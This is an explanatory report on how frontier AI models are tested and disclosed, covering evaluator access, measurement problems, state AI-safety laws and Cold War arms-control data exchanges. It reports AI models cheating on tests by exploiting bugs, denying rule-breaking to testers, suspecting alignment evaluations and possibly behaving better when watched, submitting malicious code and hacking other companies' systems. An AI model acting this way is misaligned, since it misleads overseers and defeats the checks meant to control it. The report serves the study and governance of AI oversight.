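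Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in AI development would help others go faster too.

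That is a serious reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two informed parties disagreed about the threshold after seeing much the same evidence, which suggests that its definition was part of the problem.

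Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could show to be false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. On this view, confidential access can't replace published evidence, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good audit would test.

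### Governments and rivals as testers

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's testing concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons.

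A count of assessments doesn't tell the public what CAISI found. The agreements were voluntary, and the centre lacked permanent legal standing. The government also has its own interests. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Even if CAISI's scientists are unbiased, another state would have little reason to trust their findings on an American model's limits.

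Private disclosure to a government can still affect a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed US officials the models' capabilities before launch and, at their request, limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners.

Competing developers have the skill to test each other and a strong motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Mint reported that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had been negotiating a binding testing agreement earlier that year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models over an ordinary software connection, without keeping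 the other's data.

It is unclear whether the deal took effect or was called off. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that it fell through after reaching the contract stage, while Mint described the talks as continuing. The South Korean broadcaster SBS cited a source who said nobody could be sure whether the companies had finalised the agreement before an unreleased OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems in July. Both companies declined to comment.

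Even a signed deal would have covered only models on sale, leaving out those used only inside the companies, which outsiders know least about. It would also have carried legal risk. According to SBS, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei feared that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law, and subscribers filed a class action in September over the industry's talk of slowing down together.

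| Check | What the testers could use | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test of GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions, biology filter off | 8 days | Not stated |
| Software test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final version, one with fewer restrictions, and raw reasoning | Not stated | OpenAI had to approve |
| Four-company pilot | Best internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | One month | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not veto |
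| October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report only | Not stated | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | About 11 weeks of data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR team inside Anthropic | Systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Continuing | No veto, limited redactions |
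| CAISI | Models before release | Not reported | Not reported |
| Proposed OpenAI–Anthropic deal | Commercial models only | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why one score can mislead

Testers with good access can still get an unclear result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts, and its score depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

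| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

Under its usual rule of counting cheating as failure, METR could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. It published all three figures and called none of them robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, so the outside check depended partly on the developer's own numbers. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

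A single-try average can also hide a model's inconsistency. Suppose Larch answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, and testers then ask each question five times. If Larch always fails the same 3%, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly all five times. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly all five times (0.97^5).

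The figure a disclosure should lead with depends on the danger. Someone trying to misuse a model may need only one success, so the best performance matters most for a dangerous capability and the worst matters most for a safeguard. If a model refuses a request 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in five attempts.

### Models that suspect a test

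Every test described so far assumes that a model behaves much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness threatens this assumption, most seriously in alignment tests, which measure what a model will choose to do. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, even if it suspects a test, but good behavior under the same suspicion is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

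Models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The company acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also records more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review.

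The 96% is how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. Models can also be wrong about what a test measures. Forkast reported that in one test by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted and was completely wrong about what they were measuring in about 70% of a set of samples.

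The effect on readers could still be large. Calder's rigorous test missed 10% of dangerous models, and a reassuring result lowered the chance of danger from 30% to 4.5%. If the test measures behaviour, and half of all dangerous models recognise it and behave perfectly while being tested, it misses 55% of them (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The same result then lowers the chance of danger only to about 21%. Nobody knows what proportion of dangerous models would actually do this.

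Improvement over time also becomes hard to interpret. In a July 2026 test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or more careful when they think someone is watching. Suspicion may not explain everything, however. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which covers the same investigation, reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack, although the model may not have believed it.

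GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported the cheating. This gave METR some reassurance that worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or only hides its faults better, since that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

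### Whether behaviour can prove safety

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalise this worry in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and policies increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has limited power to cause catastrophe. Most of this evidence comes from observing the model's behaviour. But a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. The likelihood ratio described earlier is therefore 1, and more tests of the same kind do not change it.

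One paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper also defines an "audit gap" for each law or policy, which is the difference between the access its evidence assumes and the access independent testers can get. It grades access on five levels: observing a model's behaviour, seeing documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and testers embedded by the state. In each of the seven main cases, testers had too little access to check everything the law or policy called for.

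Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, and can measure bias or robustness. They object only to relying on these tests alone for claims that a capability is absent, where they want testers to examine the model's internal activity as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

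One reply is that perfect concealment is a demanding assumption, because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the model never slips in any test or in millions of ordinary uses. METR relied on this kind of evidence when it took into account Opus 4.6's uneventful weeks in public use. The reply is good for faults that would show up often, but much weaker for a model that would misbehave only in a rare, high-stakes situation, because ordinary use may never produce one.

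A developer that can't prove a dangerous capability is absent can instead assume it is present and add safeguards, as OpenAI did in biology. Testers then have to show that the safeguards work, which is still hard, but one successful attempt to bypass them is enough to prove that they don't. This approach doesn't work for hidden objectives, because a company that assumed its model was secretly hostile would presumably not release it.

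Internal evidence also has limits, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap alone. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one response in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, it would catch 95 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. An investigator who can follow up each alarm would find the probe useful, but its results would be poor grounds for a public statement that a model is or isn't deceptive. A probe may also fail on kinds of deception absent from its training examples.

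Access has improved since 2024 and 2025, the period Seth and Sankarapu assessed. METR's six-person team inside Anthropic can investigate incidents from real work, when the model had fewer cues that it was being tested. But Seth and Sankarapu count only access that testers can routinely get and exclude special arrangements, so by their rule METR's team would not yet narrow the gap.

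## What laws and voluntary pledges require

Developers can refuse to let METR into their offices, but laws now require them to disclose some information. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

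*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish some version of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The nine differ much more on outside evaluation. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for it after fierce opposition. California's added one in July 2025 and then removed it, while Illinois kept its version.

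### Who must disclose what

The three state laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation.

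This section takes the main duties on large developers directly from statutes, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For Europe, it relies on two summaries, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

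| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement planned from August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | Published by the release date, with risk assessments in summary | Same as California | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Sent to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market |
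| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York | Model report describes how the developer uses the model |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | AI Office can request information and access to models |
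| Strongest sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Enforcement can include recalling a model |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws are alike partly because New York's lawmakers replaced much of their bill with California's text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to March 27, 2026.

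### Laws that require a document but not its contents

Suppose Calder trained Larch with enough computing power to come under SB 53 but earned only $400 million last year. When Calder releases Larch, it must publish seven facts: Calder's web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages Larch supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns dangerous capabilities. The law's section on penalties applies only to large developers, so California couldn't use it to fine Calder even if Calder published none of them.

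If Calder's revenue passes $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. This is much closer to a capability disclosure, but the assessments are those called for by a framework that Calder writes itself. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models, but it doesn't set a threshold or name a test. The final text doesn't prescribe any particular standards for these plans, and neither did an earlier version, according to a legislative analysis for the California Assembly.

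The laws specify what the least informative items must contain and leave the most informative ones to the developer. None of the three state laws requires a developer to report how it got the best performance from its model, what human experts scored on the same test, or how many tests it ran, so Calder could comply by publishing the result of its weak test in one line.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only some damage to its reputation. But the threat of a fine also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Anyone with access to Calder's records can check whether it kept a promise to test Larch every three months with at least 50 expert-written questions, but it is hard to show that Calder broke a promise to test "as appropriate".

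Some provisions outside California require slightly more. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles the ten topics, and its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. That office could improve disclosure more than the statute has by specifying what "in detail" means. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to make developers' claims easier to verify. This would help a project such as Evaluation Cards collect results, but the format would not make a vague summary more specific.

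The EU Code goes furthest on the quality of testing methods. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A regulator could use this to challenge weak elicitation much more easily than under SB 53. However, someone still has to decide what counts as the state of the art, which may change within months in AI testing.

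All three states also require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. The silent revision rates show that such justifications can omit many changes.

An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. The reporting form in all three states also covers whether the incident involved internal use. But few events qualify. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the event must cause harm on the catastrophic scale, or the model must deceive its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

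Calder might therefore not have to report a theft of Larch's weights until somebody was hurt. Under the same definition, it is doubtful that a developer has to report a model for breaking into other companies' systems, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in July 2026, if nobody is injured and the model didn't deceive the developer. A regulator could learn from these events with the least harm, because the damage hasn't happened yet.

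### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may remove information from a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good rule, but it covers only information removed from the document, so a developer that never mentions a test doesn't have to explain leaving it out.

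The ban on misleading statements may be more useful against selective reporting. All three state laws forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. Suppose Calder ran five tests, four of which raised alarms, and announced only that Larch had stayed below the danger threshold in testing. That is true of one test, but if the state found out about the other four, a court could well find the statement misleading. Calder could defend itself by showing that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable, but that would be hard with four alarms on record.

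The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If the state caught one false statement in ten, each false statement would cost a company at most $100,000 on average for a first offence, before legal fees and bad publicity. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent for companies that sell to governments and banks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a member of the public who suspects a false report can complain but cannot sue.

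### The case for "trust but verify"

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's basic design in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may be wrong by the time it takes effect, while waiting for certainty leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies then check those disclosures.

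There are good reasons to let companies choose their own testing methods. A legislature that had written a list of required tests in 2025 might now be collecting scores on tests that every leading model passes. A company can change its methods without waiting for the law to be amended. The people who know most about a model's dangers also still mostly work for the company that built it.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. It must also set up a confidential channel for summaries of risks from internal use and protect those summaries from leaks. But the statute doesn't tell the office to test the claims in the summaries, give it a right to inspect models, or require anyone to audit developers. The attorney general can sue over a false statement but has no regular source of evidence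 about whether a statement is false.

Employees who speak up are the main source of evidence that a developer doesn't fully control. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for assessing or managing serious risks for reporting to the authorities when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. But a state that relies on insiders learns about a problem only when one of them notices it, understands it and is willing to take the risk of reporting it.

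*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The requirement begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must explain its methods, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

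The audit would reveal if a company never ran a test it had promised, but not necessarily if the promised test was a bad one, because the auditor checks compliance and not whether the model is dangerous. If Calder's framework calls for the weak test and Calder runs it as described, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the copies of the audit report that it must give state officials may be redacted. Illinois officials could therefore know less about the audit than the auditor does, so much would depend on how clearly the auditor wrote its public findings.

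After a year, it is hard to tell how well SB 53 has worked. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first report on incidents, which will combine the figures and omit companies' names, isn't due until January 2027. The matching reports from New York and Illinois are due in 2028 and 2029. Developers' model reports are public, but leading companies published them before any law required it, and developers can use an existing system card to comply with SB 53. A detailed model report in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law made reports more detailed.

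Singer and colleagues also treat basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to build more capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's close ties to its subject give its contributors unusual expertise, but also some reason to favor the law. One writer now works at the state office that receives the filings, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI.

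### Models at work inside the company

The biggest gap is in the rules for internally deployed models, which a developer uses for sensitive work such as AI research, whether or not it also sells them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Calder could therefore use a new version of Larch for a year to write its training code and design its next model without publishing a report on that version.

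The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators chose, in late amendments, to take assessments of internal models out of the public disclosure rules and require confidential summaries for the state instead. All three state laws now require those summaries, but none specifies what a summary should contain. Calder could send California a single sentence: "We assessed internal use of Larch under our framework and judged the catastrophic risk to be low." That might satisfy the law, but an official who read it would not know what Larch is used for.

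The wording is also loose about when the summary is due. Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set its own schedule and inform the state in writing, while New York and Illinois must agree to the schedule.

The EU Code requires slightly more. The model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and staff may have started relying on the model long before then. Charnock and three co-authors point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer should disclose about this use.

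Their proposal is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. It has 15 example questions in four categories, each with an answer to the objections developers are likely to raise.

| Category | Examples of what to report | What developers may fear | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to those on sale, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of internal computing | Competitors learn the company's strategy or speed up in response | Delay publication, give rough or normalised figures, or tell only regulators and trusted evaluators |
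| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Competitors copy working methods, or the press attacks the lack of oversight | Publish a general summary and share the details in confidence |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place, how the developer tried to defeat it, and how models scored on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or a misaligned model learn how to evade the safeguards | Describe general methods in public and specific safeguards through secure channels |
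| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders see that internal rules are weak | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

If Calder answered the questions about usage, it might report that Larch writes code, generates training data and works for up to six hours without human steering, and that human experts review 8% of the changes it makes to the training process. The official who received only the one-sentence summary would then have several reasons to follow up. A competitor could not learn how to build Larch from these facts.

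The proposal is persuasive on trade secrets because developers already publish much of this kind of information. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic reported that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment over a 24-hour period before making the model widely available to its own staff, and that staff who used the model averaged a fourfold gain in productivity. Competitors could learn something from these statements, but the companies evidently considered that risk acceptable.

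The answer to concerns about racing is weaker. If Calder reported that half its computing power had moved to internal research, its rivals might move theirs too. Charnock and co-authors would give such figures only to regulators, or to evaluators bound by a non-disclosure agreement. That lowers the risk of a race, but the public loses one of the best signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic made the same trade-off when it redacted METR's assessment of its research speed. Some figures could probably be published after six months or a year, when they would be less useful to competitors but still show the trend.

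Developers that can't answer all 15 questions could start with four: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number, and the shorter list leaves out test scores and how long a model works without human steering, so a company could answer most of it in general language. The answers would still be a large improvement on the one-sentence summary.

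Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how the developer uses its models. Reports tied to product releases would miss work that never leads to a product. But early reports would depend on the developer recognising a significant change and admitting to it, and there is no agreed definition of one.

The proposal also addresses whether disclosure might make companies less careful. A developer that must report what it finds may avoid looking too closely. It might also cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. Confidential reporting reduces the first problem but can't remove it, because regulators may also react badly.

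Verification is the hardest problem, because outsiders can reach an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that others can later hold against them. But this deterrent works only if misleading claims are discovered, and claims about internal models are the least likely to be. Outside checks can help a great deal. In one case Charnock and colleagues cite, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities that a written description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed.

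A separate question is whether the public should learn of a new capability when it appears or only when the product is released. Anthropic offered legislators a Frontier Model Transparency Framework while they were debating the state bills. According to CSIS, the framework would require developers to disclose their safety practices, but would apply only to the largest developers and systems. Outsiders would learn how a company looks for dangerous abilities, but not necessarily that it had recently found one.

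Anthropic has gone further in practice. Before releasing Mythos, it published detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in the model's hacking ability, which gave people who defend computer networks a warning they could use. A rule could require the same of every developer by counting the disclosure deadline from the discovery of a major new capability rather than from the model's release. Developers would need to define "major" beforehand, or they could always decide that the latest improvement was too small to mention.

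### What signatories of pledges have to reveal

Voluntary pledges can move faster than laws, but they are informative only if they commit a company to disclose a specific fact to a specific reader by a specific date. The White House Accord of September 2026 meets part of this standard because its six signatories agreed to outside audits, which require them to show their work to somebody outside the company. Since the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, two companies could both pass an audit without their results being comparable, and the public would learn little from the word "audited" unless the auditors published what they had checked.

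The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that several leading developers signed in December 2026, are also a pledge. Signing shows that a company is willing to be associated with certain aims and lets journalists and governments quote those aims back to it, but it doesn't show what any of the company's models can do.

State law could give such promises some force. SB 53 bans misleading statements by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the documents the law requires. If Calder announced that it had passed an audit for catastrophic risk when the auditor had found serious faults, California could have a case against it even though the audit was voluntary.

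### Telling a government what the public can't know

Some capabilities are dangerous to describe. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

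The companies gave the government the dangerous details and told the public only that the details existed. Many readers could act on that alone. US officials urged a faster move to new forms of encryption, and an engineer can replace an old system without knowing exactly how someone might break it. Publishing the method would have helped attackers before most organisations had time to switch.

The state laws do not seem to have required the companies to report this discovery. A newly discovered weakness that has harmed nobody doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and discovering a mathematical result isn't releasing a model. The government found out because the companies chose to tell it. A rule for such cases could require a developer to notify a named agency within days, and to tell the public about the notification as soon as it was safe to do so.

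Confidential disclosure requires a lot of trust in whoever receives it. The National Security Agency protects American communications but also collects foreign intelligence, so it may want a weakness kept secret. A bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption this year has to trust the companies and the government about how urgent it is. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies.

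## Military data exchanges between rival blocs

California can fine a company that misleads it, but no court could have punished the Soviet Union for lying to the United States about its missiles. Each country expected the other to cheat if it could get away with it. Yet from 1988 until 2023, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) regularly exchanged detailed lists of their nuclear missiles, and for most of that time each also sent officers to the other's bases to check the lists.

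Earlier attempts to exchange data had gone badly. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could not even agree on how many soldiers were in Central Europe.

### Fifteen years of counting soldiers

In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered troops in the two Germanys, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries. NATO wanted each side to cut its ground troops to about 700,000, so the size of each cut depended on how many troops that side started with.

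NATO put the Pact's ground troops in the area at 925,000 and its own at 777,000, as Brady recounts in *Negotiating European Security* (1981). The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops. NATO updated its estimates that December and still counted over 150,000 more Pact ground troops than the Pact had declared. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw more than 260,000 troops by NATO's count but 105,000 by its own, which was fewer than the number in dispute.

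Both sides may have reported their totals honestly. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted people doing jobs that ground forces normally do. A uniformed soldier who spent the year building roads might appear in NATO's total but not the Pact's. Brady thought this could explain the gap, but nobody could show that it did without more detail.

In 1978 the two sides broke their totals down further and found that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for figures on individual divisions. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised, and that NATO couldn't promise more detail would settle anything. The objection was reasonable, because the Pact would have given up military information without any assurance of an agreement. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

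Jonathan Dean, a former head of the American delegation, put the gap between Western and Eastern counts of Warsaw Pact troops at about 180,000 in 1986. In *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, he raised the possibility that Soviet divisions in East Germany had fewer soldiers than Western intelligence believed. If so, the Soviet Union was withholding information that would have reassured the West. The theory that silence means bad news doesn't work well here, because a general has reason to hide that his division is half-empty.

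Dean proposed that the two sides stop arguing about the starting figures and inspect a sample of units after the first withdrawals. Washington had considered a similar approach, and a document released by the CIA describes a plan to find out whether the Soviet Union would accept verifiable cuts if NATO postponed agreement on the data. In December 1985 NATO formally proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops leave, after which inspectors would establish how many remained. The talks still ended in 1989 without an agreement.

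By then the Pact had changed its mind about publishing figures. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his allies that NATO already knew their strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He warned that Western intelligence would notice if the published figures were too low, and that inspectors would find out on the spot if they were too high. "We can no longer hide anything," he said, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). Because he was speaking in private, his remarks are unusually good evidence that the prospect of checks can make a government report accurately.

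The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that the Warsaw Pact's figures filled a page of the Soviet newspaper Pravda in January 1989. The figures listed 59,470 Pact tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. The Pact included light tanks, which NATO left out. It also counted artillery down to a calibre of 75 millimetres, while NATO stopped at 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. American officials were still pleased, because the Pact had admitted to a large advantage and common counting rules could fix the remaining differences.

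Those rules came with the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but another data dispute followed within weeks. American officials suspected that the Soviet declaration was short by 20,000 to 40,000 pieces of equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, US intelligence lowered that estimate to 2,000 or 3,000 in January 1991, and the dispute stopped threatening the treaty. This time the suspicions had been wrong, and the Americans needed better evidence of their own to discover that.

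The problem in Vienna probably went beyond counting rules. Christoph Bluth, who used East German military archives, found that the Warsaw Pact had been trying to preserve its advantages while restraining West German forces. A government with that aim has little reason to help clear up confusion that works in its favour.

### An agreed list with no inspectors

Numbers for long-range nuclear weapons were easier to agree on. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, they attached a short memorandum stating how many of these weapons each had. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces both sides' declarations.

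| Declared on June 18, 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

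The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981. To reach the lower limit, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33. Neither disputed the other's count. Missile silos are easier to count than soldiers because they are large, stay in place and show up in satellite photographs.

For the same reason, American intelligence learned little new from the declarations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States relied for verification on its own satellites and other equipment, which treaties call national technical means, rather than on the declarations. The list was useful because it showed whether both sides were applying the definitions in the same way. If the Soviet Union had declared 1,300 land-based launchers while American satellite images showed 1,398, the two sides would have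 known to ask what each meant by a launcher.

SALT II also dealt with facts that satellites couldn't see. A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether the missile inside has one warhead or several, so the treaty counted every missile of a type as having several if either side had ever tested that type with several. This rule would sometimes overcount, but each side could apply it without looking inside the other's silos.

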